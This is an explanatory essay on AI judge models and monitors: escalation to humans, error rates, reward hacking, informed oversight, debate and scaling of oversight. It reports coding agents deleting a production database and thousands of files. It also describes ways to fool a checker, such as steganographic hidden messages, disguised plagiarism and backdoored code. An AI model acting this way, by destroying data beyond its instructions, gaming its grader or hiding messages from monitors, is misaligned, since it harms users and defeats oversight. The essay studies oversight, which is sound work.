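# Judge Models That Use More Inference Compute Than the Models They Check, and Escalation to Humans When the Judge Is Unsure

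## How a judge model and a human reviewer fit together

A judge model is an AI model that reads the output of another model (the overseen model), compares it with an instruction or a written policy, and returns a verdict or score, such as "allow", "block" or "7 out of 10". Developers use judges because AI systems now write more text and code, and take more actions on computers, than people could review. Most judges are ordinary language models with a special prompt or some extra training. A judge can even be a copy of the model it checks.

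A human reviewer may back up a judge model. Escalation means passing a case to that reviewer, or to a judge that uses more compute, instead of having the first judge decide it. One proposal for making these checks trustworthy is to use a judge that is stronger than the model it checks, spends more compute on the case, and escalates to a human when it is unsure. A small example shows most of the difficulties with this proposal.

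### From request to verdict

Coding agents are language models that work on a computer by issuing commands, and they sometimes delete things they shouldn't. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and a single API call to the company's cloud provider, as Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Anthropic's agent Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Because agents can delete data this quickly, a check is only useful if it happens before the command runs.

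Suppose a programmer types "free up some disk space" and goes off to do something else. The agent lists the largest folders, finds one named "old_exports" that nobody has opened for a year, and writes a command to delete it. The command is only text until the software around the agent executes it, and that software can hold it back while a judge reads it.

The judge needs the programmer's request and the exact command to decide whether the request covers the command. The agent's own explanation ("these files are clearly obsolete") could persuade the judge to reach a bad verdict, so the system described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* removes such explanations first. It also removes the output of earlier commands, because a file or a web page may contain planted instructions. As a result, the judge cannot always tell where the agent got a name or a file path.

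If the programmer had written "delete old_exports", the judge would let the command run. If the agent had tried to delete the programmer's whole home folder, the judge should block it. The agent then gets a refusal, usually with a reason, and can look for something safer to delete. Blocking a deletion is harmless because the files stay where they are, but some other actions can't be blocked so safely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, gives the example of a self-driving car heading for a wall, where stopping the agent's commands is not enough because something else then has to steer.

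The actual case is harder to judge than either of these. The instruction "Free up some disk space" clearly authorises deleting something but doesn't specify what, and the folder might be junk or the only copy of last year's accounts. So the judge escalates to the programmer, who sees the command and the reason for the doubt, and answers yes or no while the command is on hold.

Anthropic's log of real incidents includes a similar case. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a code project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Anthropic's judge is meant to block such a command outright, since the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. Other designs would send it to a person. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems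 using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025), a proposal for deciding which tools an agent may use, has the judge estimate both the risk of the request and its own uncertainty. If either number exceeds its threshold, the case goes to a human security officer. It makes sense to estimate them separately, because a judge can be quite certain that an action is dangerous and quite uncertain about one that looks mild.

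Claude Code asks the programmer to approve every command by default, but Anthropic found that users accept 93% of the prompts and, over time, stop paying close attention to them. If a judge model decides the clear cases, the programmer has fewer prompts to read.

### Counting the errors

A judge can make two kinds of error: flagging a harmless action (a false alarm) or passing a bad one (a missed problem). In a hypothetical example, a judge checks 1,000 proposed actions, 100 of which are bad, and someone later determines which ones were bad. Assume for now that the judge can't escalate to a human, so it blocks every action it flags.

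| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | 80 | 20 (missed problems) | 100 |
| Harmless action | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad actions that the judge flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share of bad actions that it misses, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Some papers use "sensitivity" for recall and "specificity" for the share of harmless actions that the judge passes, here 95%.

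Precision depends on both the judge and the base rate, the share of all actions that are bad, and it drops steeply when bad actions are rare. The overall share of correct verdicts is also a poor guide when bad actions are rare. This judge gets 935 of 1,000 right, but a judge that passed every action would get 900 right.

Some real judges reach such extremes. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested several judges on records of agents' runs. One judge with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size) checked the runs step by step and flagged every clean one. Another step-by-step judge, with 14 billion parameters, flagged none of the clean runs. The smaller judge's flags were no better than random selection at identifying runs with problems.

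Many judges return a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more of the bad actions but also stops more of the harmless ones. Changing the threshold in either direction reduces the errors in one row of the table and increases those in the other.

Escalation might reduce these errors. Suppose the same judge hands over the 100 cases it is least sure about, and these include 12 of its 20 missed problems and 30 of its 45 false alarms. If the human decides all 100 correctly, 8 missed problems and 15 false alarms remain. Recall rises to 92%, and the false positive rate falls below 2%. If the judge picked 100 cases at random instead, it would hand over only about six or seven of its 65 errors. The benefit therefore depends on the judge being unsure about the cases it gets wrong, and on the human deciding those cases correctly.

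### Training and deployment

In the example, the judge stopped one command but did not change the agent. A judge that watches a model in real use and stops actions or raises alerts is called a monitor. Judges are also used earlier, during training, where their scores change the overseen model.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A simple program can score a sum with a known answer, but no such program can score an essay or decide whether an agent tidied a disk sensibly, so developers use a judge for those tasks. The agent would practise on a disposable copy of a computer. When it deleted "old_exports", the judge would give it a low score, and after many such episodes it would become less likely to delete folders on a vague request.

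An error therefore has different consequences in monitoring and in training. A monitor that misses one bad deletion lets through only that deletion, while a training judge that regularly misses deletions inside long scripts rewards the model for putting them there. This is called reward hacking, where a model scores well with the judge without doing what the judge was meant to reward. Shah and colleagues point out that when bad behaviour disappears during training, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge can no longer detect. They advise developers to check the finished model with different techniques from those used to train it, and to keep monitors distinct from the training methods as well.

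The two uses also call for a different balance of errors. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI built an automatic reviewer for computer code. In training, they write, a checker can afford to be over-sensitive, and it may have extra information about what the task required. A reviewer in daily use has to work out what the programmer intended, and programmers will ignore it or switch it off if it raises too many false alarms. They accepted somewhat lower recall for that reason. Shah and colleagues put more weight on recall in deployment, because a monitor may be the last barrier before harm. I do not think these positions conflict much

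Human colleagues and tests can still catch a missed bug in a code change, but no further check follows once a monitor lets a deletion run.

### Capability and inference compute

The two main ways to make a judge stronger are to use a more capable model and to let the same model do more work on each case. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each additional token takes more computation.

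A judge can use extra inference compute to reason for longer, answer the same question several times, or use tools. In the disk-space case, it could work out step by step which files the command would match. It could answer the question five times, and a three-to-two split would be a sign of doubt. It could also open the folder and look for another copy of the files. Tools clearly helped OpenAI's code reviewer. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 read the whole code project and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

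Capability and inference compute are separate settings, so a small model can reason at length and a large one can answer in a single token. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) varies them separately, comparing ten models as judges and running each at low and medium reasoning effort on a classification task. Anthropic's judge for Claude Code uses one capable model that first gives a one-token yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's counterpart runs a strong model at a low reasoning setting. They also found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and discerning what the user intended.

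A smaller model can be a better judge than a larger one, though. OpenAI has released two fairly small models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, that read a written policy and decide whether a text breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that both beat the company's larger model gpt-5-thinking on a test that required correct verdicts under several policies at once. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports closer results on public data, using F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On a 2022 moderation set, both small models scored 82.9%, against 79.8% for gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a set of user queries to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking scored 81.0%, ahead of the 20-billion-parameter model (79.9%) and the 120-billion-parameter model (79.3%).

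These figures are weak evidence about the value of reasoning, since gpt-5-thinking reasons too. Special training in applying policies probably helped the small judges, and the two performed almost equally well despite a sixfold difference in size. Size may well matter more when the judge is checking agents, because deciding whether a vague request authorizes an irreversible command is a broader task than sorting chat messages.

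### The two-part proposal

The proposal is to use a judge model that is more capable than the model it oversees and to give it more inference compute. The judge hands a case to a human whenever it is unsure of its verdict.

Researchers disagree about how strong a judge needs to be. In the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Stephen McAleer argues that capable agents will eventually outsmart small monitors, so graders and monitors have to scale up with the agents. Noam Brown, who gave the talk on his behalf, thinks a weaker model may still manage because monitoring is easier than acting. McAleer's compute goes largely into training a robust judge, rather than into having the judge use more inference compute on each case. Shah and colleagues expect judges to be cheaper to run and usually weaker than the models they oversee, because expensive oversight of every action would be unaffordable.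 They want a judge to escalate cases where it needs further guidance, which can come from a stronger AI system or a person.

It is also unclear where the stronger judge would come from. A developer can use this year's model to check last year's, but it has nothing more capable to check its best model, so it can only give the judge extra inference compute, tools and special training. These take money and time. OpenAI, for example, has devoted as much as 16% of total compute to safety reasoning in some of its launches. Experiments are needed to show whether the extra resources improve the verdicts, and whether a model in training learns to satisfy a stronger judge honestly or just to fool it more cleverly.

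A judge that is confident in a wrong answer won't escalate the case to a person, so escalation depends on the judge being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Someone also has to decide how unsure the judge must be before it interrupts a person. That person then receives the cases that a strong model could not settle, often with less time and context than the model had. The programmer in the disk-space example can handle this well because they know what is in the folder, but a security officer who has never heard of "old_exports" may have to rely entirely on the judge's description of it.

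## Why the judge should be stronger than the model it judges

A model trained on a judge's scores learns to produce what the judge can recognise as good. If the judge can't tell a careful deletion from one that happened to do no harm, training gives the model no incentive to be careful. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used this observation to argue for strong judges in essays he began publishing in the mid-2010s. In his view, as well as being capable, the judge should have all the information the overseen model has about the quality of its own output.

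### What the judge has to know

Christiano starts with an agent that takes a single action and an overseer who rewards it. The overseer, his term for the judge, can be a person, a model, or a person working with models. A chess program can be rewarded for winning, but most useful actions have no such endpoint, or have one that comes too late to use in training. An agent might, for example, help with basic research that improves cancer treatment decades later. The overseer therefore has to predict the action's consequences and base the reward on that prediction, so the overseer's ability limits what the agent learns. Even if the agent could find a better research plan, training will not favour it unless the overseer can see that it is better.

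The same gap can make the agent dangerous. In another of Christiano's examples, someone wants an agent to protect a network from attack and rewards it whenever no attack seems to have happened. If only the agent knows whether it stopped an attack or hid it, it earns the same reward either way. Examining the output more closely may not help, since a stream of bits crossing a network interface can look harmless and still do great damage.

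One response is to give a low score to anything the judge doesn't understand. Christiano thinks this gives up too much, because some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that could never use them would lose out to agents that could. It is also unclear what counts as understanding an action. A judge can foresee some consequences of any command, such as deleting a folder, but not others.

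A judge with greater general ability may still lack knowledge that the agent gained in training. Training adjusts the agent's parameters over a huge number of attempts, and those parameters come to hold whatever helped it score well, often in a form that nobody has put into words. A judge can study records of the same attempts, but it may not work out everything the agent learned. For example, it could be better than a coding agent at mathematics, law and programming but not know that folders with a certain kind of name usually hold accounts, which the agent has in effect learned.

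Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, states the requirement formally. Let U(y) be how good an output y really is by the overseer's standards, and let B(y) be the reward the overseer gives it. An agent that maximises B(y) is also doing its best to maximise U(y) if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent. Roughly, "efficient" means that the agent can't predict the overseer's mistakes. In Christiano's words, the reward should capture our preferences "for all that the agent can tell". If two outputs have the same expected reward, the agent should be unable to predict which we would prefer.

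It is easier to build a judge whose mistakes the agent can't predict than one that makes no mistakes. A judge that misreads one script in twenty at random still gives a usable signal, but one that always misreads long scripts encourages reward hacking, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

To handle random errors, Christiano suggests asking the overseer which of two actions is better and by how much, instead of having it score each action separately. If someone separately estimated how happy Alice would be in a year with and without a cup of coffee today, the difference between the estimates would be mostly noise. Two agents can then compete by each proposing an action, and at equilibrium neither does anything clearly worse than another option it could find. Comparisons don't remove a systematic blind spot, though, because both agents can learn to exploit it.

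### Plagiarism and hidden messages

Christiano's main example of a clever but badly informed judge is the overseer of an agent that is supposed to make original art. The overseer may be unable to judge a painting without knowing which other works the agent drew on. Taylor et al. (2016) use a novel as the example instead. A system trained on human novels copies one and rewrites it by a simple scheme so that a text search finds no match. A reader who had both books would notice at once, but the reader has only the new one and would have to find its source among all the novels in the training data. Because copying a book is easier than detecting the copy, the system can go undetected even if it is far less intelligent than the reader.

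A more intelligent judge helps somewhat, since it will recognise more books, but access to the system's writing process helps much more. If the system retrieved the novel from an external memory while writing, the judge can look up which novel it was and compare it with the output. The judge can do the same if the system drew on the novel through attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses particular parts of its input. Christiano considers such checks feasible. He is less hopeful about a system that has memorised the novel in its parameters, because there is no lookup to inspect, and he expects that case to need new techniques.

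In a starker example, from cryptography, Taylor et al. imagine one system that produces cat pictures and another that checks them for hidden messages to a third party. The lowest-order bits of an image barely affect how it looks, and in an honest picture they would be random. If the first system hides a message there, encrypted with the third party's public key, the bits still look random to anyone without the private key. Even a checker that is more intelligent than the sender and uses any realistic amount of inference compute will do no better than guessing unless it can observe how the sender makes the picture.

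Some of these problems are easy to fix. Arbital describes an agent that solves a Sudoku and hands over only part of its solution. The overseer can find other solutions, but most of them don't match the agent's fragment, so it can't tell whether the fragment belongs to a complete solution. A comment on the Arbital entry points out that the agent can show the rest, and that the overseer can reward it for doing so. This fix doesn't work for the cat pictures, because there is no short proof that a picture is clean, even though a decrypted message would prove that one is bad. Coding agents can face either situation. An agent can show that "old_exports" has a backup by giving its location, but it can't easily show that a long script does nothing beyond what it appears to do.

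Christiano also raised the possibility of rewarding the agent for explaining itself. The reward would be the overseer's evaluation of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that these two parts conflict when a good explanation would lower the evaluation.

Claude Code's judge doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands, which helps protect it against persuasion and planted instructions. Christiano's argument points to a drawback of this protection, since the missing output may include the listing that showed the agent this folder was the only copy. A separate model could perhaps pass on bare facts from the record, such as dates and file locations, but an attacker would then aim the planted instructions at that model.

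Other researchers want to examine the agent's thinking more directly. *Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training specialist "oversight assistants" to understand other models. People could ask them whether a model has a hidden objective, or whether its written reasoning produced its answer or only rationalised it afterwards. A judge with reliable answers to such questions would come much closer to what Christiano asks for.

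For agents that attack the judge, he thinks the overseer should be smarter than the agent, see some of its thinking, and inspect an action before it runs. A defender normally has to guard against every possible attack, while the attacker picks one. If the defender can watch the attacker choose, it can concentrate on the chosen attack.

This defence can fail because an agent can exploit the judge without intending to. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it can reinforce a habit that happens to trigger a flaw in the judge. The agent's reasoning would then contain no plan for the judge to find.

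### Paying for an expensive judge

A judge that must have the agent's knowledge and also forecast long-term consequences may need many times the agent's computation. Developers will be tempted to replace it with a signal that takes little compute, such as the number of tests the agent's code passes. Christiano accepts such signals as hints early in training, when the agent would otherwise almost never do anything worth rewarding. For example, nearly every random string of characters is a terrible email, so partial credit or a few good examples can get learning started. Training should then shift towards the judge's reward, so that the simpler signal never becomes the definition of success.

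His main remedy for the cost is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from all its attempts but the overseer scores only some of them. Suppose one attempt costs $1 to run and $10 to judge. The average cost per attempt is $11 if the overseer judges every attempt, $2 if it judges one in ten, and $1.10 if it judges one in a hundred.

Developers can also choose which attempts the agent practises on. Where a few decisions matter far more than the rest, Christiano would show them to the agent more often and reduce the reward for each by the same factor. If irreversible commands make up 1% of a coding agent's work, they could make up 10% of its training, with each given about a tenth of its usual weight. The agent gets more practice on them while their total influence on training stays about the same. He admits that nobody really knows how to handle mistakes that are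 both very rare and very harmful, since there are so few examples to learn from.

Wei Dai, who debated these ideas with Christiano online, asked how a developer whose overseer uses so much compute could compete with developers whose reward functions use less. Christiano replied that the extra compute is acceptable if the overseer gives few enough scores. An overseer that uses ten times as much compute as the agent should score less than a tenth of what the agent does. He added that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works.

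Dai also worried about what the agent learns to do internally. An agent trained on a simple reward function can build an accurate model of that function and search through many candidate actions for one that scores well. An agent trained by an overseer ten times its size is too small to contain an accurate model of the overseer. It would have to use a rough one, and since each candidate would take more computation to evaluate, it could consider fewer of them. It might therefore end up less capable than the agent trained on the simple function, even if the overseer rarely gave a score. Christiano's arithmetic doesn't resolve this, because scoring fewer attempts reduces the compute needed for oversight but doesn't make the overseer easier to predict. How much capability the agent loses probably depends on the task. For example, it could learn to avoid deleting unfamiliar folders without simulating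 all the reasoning that led the judge to penalise it.

Sampling also helps only during training. An agent can still learn not to delete backups if the judge scores one attempt in ten, but in deployment, a monitor that reads one command in ten would miss a deletion in any of the other nine. Developers who can't afford to run a strong judge on every deployed action need a cheaper check to decide which actions it should see.

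### When no stronger model exists

A developer has no stronger model to judge its best one, so the judge's advantage has to come from something other than a stronger model. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) uses DeepMind's Go program to show how a model can produce judgements better than its own first guess. AlphaGo Zero learns one function that suggests moves and another that predicts who will win. Before choosing a move, it runs 1,600 steps of search, using both functions to explore how the game might continue. Training teaches the move-suggesting function to predict the move chosen after the search. Better suggestions then improve the search, which gives the function a better target to learn from.

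Christiano proposes the same loop for judgement. The developer calls a model many times, perhaps to break a question into parts and answer each one, or to extend its reasoning by updating a set of notes. The combined result should be better than a single quick answer from the same model, so the slower process can supervise the faster one. In the disk-space case, one call could list the files that a command would delete, another could look for copies, and a third could compare the findings with what the programmer asked for.

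In Go, every simulated game ends with a winner, even when both sides play badly, which gives the search a real result to check against. Most judgements lack this, and a model doesn't get such a result by thinking for longer about whether "free up some disk space" covers a particular folder. Christiano also says the method depends on the starting model. If that model is close enough to being aligned, thinking for longer may make it both smarter and more aligned. More time would not make a model more honest if it is disposed to protect its copy from criticism.

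In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano described linking judge and agent more closely by having the planner and the supervisor share one network and receive the same data from the environment. The supervisor would be a "head", an extra output attached to that network, and would be rewarded in training for accurate answers about the planner's actions. If the planner proposed using an outside tool, the supervisor could rate that as risky. If the planner went ahead, both would receive the result.

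Alfour doubted that the supervisor could handle the complex and dangerous plans an advanced AI might one day have to propose, since nobody can safely train it on similar ones. Christiano asked why the planner would generalise to such plans if the supervisor didn't. That is a fair reply about ability, because both draw on the same network, but it doesn't show that the supervisor will report what the network has learned. Christiano said his own research was about exactly this failure, where the planner implicitly understands a consequence and the supervisor doesn't use that understanding when it answers questions. The supervisor's training depends on people, with AI help, recognising accurate answers, and where they can't, it may learn to give answers they would believe.

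A judge made from the same model also needs more compute than the agent had for the relevant decision, which can be hard to provide. A coding agent may have worked for hours before it issues a command, while the programmer won't wait more than a few seconds for the check. The judge may not need hours, because its question is narrower, but it can still have less compute than the agent had. During training, the judge sees each attempt separately, while the training process can try a million attempts and reinforce the few that fooled the judge. The judge may also share the agent's mistakes, and more thinking doesn't necessarily correct those.

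### High-compute alignment

In their talk, Brown and McAleer propose using the compute earlier, to train the judge. McAleer objects to training an agent with a lot of compute and then adding a little alignment training at the end, because the model may be able to distinguish the alignment exercises from real work and behave well only in the exercises. He wants alignment to take place throughout the compute-intensive reinforcement learning, with a grader that is hard to fool.

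Developers would train the grader, or discriminator, in a game against another model, the generator. The generator produces records of agents at work that are meant to be misclassified, and the grader has to tell reward hacking from honest work. Each time the generator succeeds, it exposes a weakness for the grader to fix, and with enough rounds the grader should become robust. Developers would then use it to score agents in training and to monitor them in deployment. Using the same grader for both conflicts with the advice from Shah and colleagues to keep monitors distinct from the training methods, because an agent that has learned to satisfy the grader in training will also satisfy the monitor.

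The game needs ground truth, an independent way to know whether a record contains hacking. Without it, nobody can tell whether the generator has fooled the discriminator. A full set of hidden tests provides ground truth for a program, but there is mostly none for a vague request about disk space. McAleer acknowledges in the talk that a discriminator could become very robust on the first kind of task and still fail on the second. For tasks without ground truth, he looks to scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising models more capable than the supervisor.

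### Weak judges with help

Most work on scalable oversight looks for a procedure that lets a weaker judge reach the right verdict, instead of relying on a stronger judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such procedure, debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. They hoped each debater would expose the other's errors, so that the best strategy for both would be to tell the truth convincingly. The judge would then need to recognise a good rebuttal, which may be much easier than finding the flaw unaided.

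Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 two-choice questions from each of nine sets. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. All four models are now several generations old. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it, and with the judge answering alone.

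Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the experimenters assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer at random. The results varied when debate was compared with the judge working alone. On questions about an article that only the debaters could read, debate helped every judge except the weakest. Letting the judge read the article helped more, even when the judge was weak, which supports Christiano's emphasis on access. On text questions where the judge and debaters had the same information, debate significantly helped only one of the two mid-strength judges. Gemini Pro 1.5 was less accurate when judging debates between copies of itself than when working alone.

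In the same experiments, when the consultant could choose which answer to argue for, judges agreed with it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Open debate, where one debater chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it, made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. None of these models had trained against the judge's verdicts. The theoretical argument that debate produces accurate supervision applies only to debaters that have finished such training, so these results are only indirect evidence about debate as a training method.

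Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the outcome changes as the gap between overseer and overseen model grows. They set up four games between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Many pairs of models played each game, and every model got one score for its play as Guard and another for its play as Houdini. The scores follow the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

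p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G is the Guard's score and H the Houdini's. With equal scores the chance is 50%, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then plotted these game scores against each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. A 400-point gap in general ability doesn't have to produce a 400-point gap in a particular game, since some games favour the Guard, and in some games extra ability helps one side more than the other.

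| Game | What the Guard does | Guard's score as ability rises | Houdini's score as ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden killer | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Checks a program for hidden malicious behaviour | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
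| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates in the last column are estimates for a chain of overseers, calculated from the fitted lines. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next, until the chain reaches the target model. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so four steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed about 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result for each game, so the low percentages already include the benefit of dividing the gap into smaller steps.

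The debate figure looks much better than the others mainly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a player making random choices in the other three games almost never wins. At 51.7%, the debate judge barely beats chance. The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The Houdinis misbehaved because a prompt told them to, and in Wargames another language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a weak judge would fail in practice, but they give little reason to rely on one when the model it judges is much stronger.

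The slopes are better evidence of the value of a stronger judge. In three of the games, more capable models made clearly better Guards. In Backdoor Code they were only slightly better, while more capable Houdinis won much more often. The stronger Houdinis won more because they were better at writing backdoors that worked, meaning that the program still passed its original tests and gave a wrong output on an input that the Houdini had chosen. A working backdoor was no more likely to escape the Guard if a stronger model had written it.

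Engels and colleagues leave stronger overseers out of their theory because they assume oversight is unnecessary when a trusted Guard is already more capable than the Houdini. Christiano's examples count against that assumption. In his example of a plagiarized novel, the plagiarist is less intelligent than its reader but succeeds because it knows which book it copied.

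## How a judge spends extra compute and what it gains

When no stronger model exists to check a developer's best one, the developer can have the judge do more work on each case. The judge can reason before it answers, give several verdicts and combine them, write criteria for the case first, or look things up and run code. These methods all use more compute than a quick verdict, and how much they help depends heavily on what the judge is deciding. For example, reasoning helps a lot with checking mathematics but can make verdicts on safety questions slightly worse.

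### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that answers immediately has to reach its verdict in the computation that produces one token. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can use the result of each step in the next. In the disk-space case, it could list the folders that match the agent's command, identify one that isn't an old export, and then compare the list with the request.

Measuring what reasoning adds requires holding everything else about the judge constant. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off. It tested three sizes (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on three standard collections of judging tasks. In each task, the judge read a prompt and two responses and had to pick the better one.

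Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code, where it also improved accuracy the most per extra token. On safety and factual knowledge it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The larger models had less to gain because they already judged better without reasoning. Capability and inference compute therefore seem to be partial substitutes, although even the largest of these models is much smaller than those a developer would use to check a leading coding agent.

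When Zhang and colleagues read individual cases, they found that reasoning helped if the judge had to verify something, such as the intermediate steps of a solution. On short factual questions, the judge usually reached the same verdict with or without reasoning, which makes sense because a model that doesn't know a date can't work it out by reasoning. When reasoning hurt, the judge changed its verdict because of considerations that had little to do with the question. Developers usually teach models to reason on problems with checkable answers and don't train them specifically to judge, so the skill may carry over only where judging resembles solving.

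Longer reasoning can also make a judge defer to the work it is checking. *SLMJury* (2026) had small judges mark solutions to school mathematics problems under different token limits. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, fell from 96.0% with a limit of 10 tokens to 85.5% with a limit of 8,192 on a problem set called GSM-Plus. On GSM8K, an easier set, it fell from 96.1% to 92.9%.

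Most of the errors at the higher limit were on solutions with some correct steps and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the student's steps, found them plausible, and accepted the conclusion. An agent's explanation of why some files are "clearly obsolete" could mislead a judge in the same way. This is another reason to remove such explanations before the judge starts reasoning, as Anthropic does.

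Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics, so the two results look contradictory. The models probably account for part of the difference, because Qwen3 was trained in long reasoning and the older Qwen2.5-3B was not. The tasks also differ, since a judge comparing two solutions has a second argument to weigh against the first. In *SLMJury*, longer reasoning did help Qwen3-4B, which rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to.

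Like judges, models that solve problems can reason for too long. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked the points at which further reasoning changed a model's answer, for better or worse. Additional reasoning helped less as the budget grew, and longer reasoning was associated with models abandoning correct answers. One of the two 32-billion-parameter models it compared kept improving for longer than the other. A response of 8,000 tokens costs 16 times as much as one of 500, so a developer who chooses the highest setting may pay much more for a worse judge. The developer has to choose the budget by testing the particular judge on the kind of case it will evaluate.

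### Several verdicts and a vote

A developer can also run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. The runs differ because a language model chooses its tokens partly at random. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time, and whether one is wrong has no bearing on whether the others are. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right, which has a probability of

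10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four judges are right. Five judges that are each 70% accurate reach 83.7% by majority vote if their errors are independent. If they all make the same errors, the developer pays five times as much for the same 70% accuracy.

Repeated runs of one model are likely to fall somewhere between these extremes. For example, a judge might be right 90% of the time on three quarters of its cases and 10% on the rest, perhaps because it consistently misreads long scripts. Its overall accuracy is again 70%. Five votes raise its accuracy on the first group to 99.1% but lower it on the rest from 10% to 0.9%.

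| Judges in this example | One verdict | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| One model that misreads a quarter of its cases | 70% | 73.6% | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Identical errors | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Adding more votes can't raise the model in the middle row above 75%. On a long script, all five of its runs agree on the wrong verdict 59% of the time, and a rule that escalates only split votes to a human would miss those errors.

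Real models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard's questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so a panel of the best models from different companies is less independent than it appears.

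Shared errors can also bias a judge towards the model it is checking. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models were by the overlap in their mistakes, and found that judges gave higher scores to models that were more like them. This extends an older finding that models favour their own outputs, and it is a problem for developers who use a copy of the agent as its judge. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as models became more capable. Both results predate today's models, so the exact figures may have changed.

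### Writing criteria for the case

Two runs of the same judge may disagree because they apply slightly different criteria. In the disk-space case, one run might give the most weight to whether the programmer could undo the deletion, and another to how closely the command fits the request. A judge can make its criteria explicit by writing them down before it evaluates anything.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built a judge around this idea in April 2025. It called the judge a generalist reward model because it can score answers to many kinds of requests in training. Older reward models typically return only a number, and running one twice on the same input gives the same result. DeepSeek's model writes its evaluation as text, so a second run can produce different criteria and a different score, and the developer can combine the results.

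The process has these steps:

1. The judge reads a request and one or more responses to it.
2. It writes principles for this particular request, such as whether a program handles unusual inputs or whether an explanation suits a beginner.
3. It criticises each response in the light of those principles.
4. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10.
5. It repeats all of this many times, with the responses in a different order, and adds up the scores.
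6. In the strongest version, a second model first estimates which of the evaluations are reliable, and only the better half count towards the total.

Adding the scores from repeated runs makes the verdict more stable and distinguishes more finely between responses. Two responses that both get 7 out of 10 in one run will rarely have the same total after 32 runs.

DeepSeek trained the judge to write principles that led to good verdicts. It first trained the judge on the judge's own evaluations that had picked the right response, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the judge whenever its scores put the best response first. A principle counted as useful if the evaluation based on it was correct, so nobody had to specify the right principles for each request.

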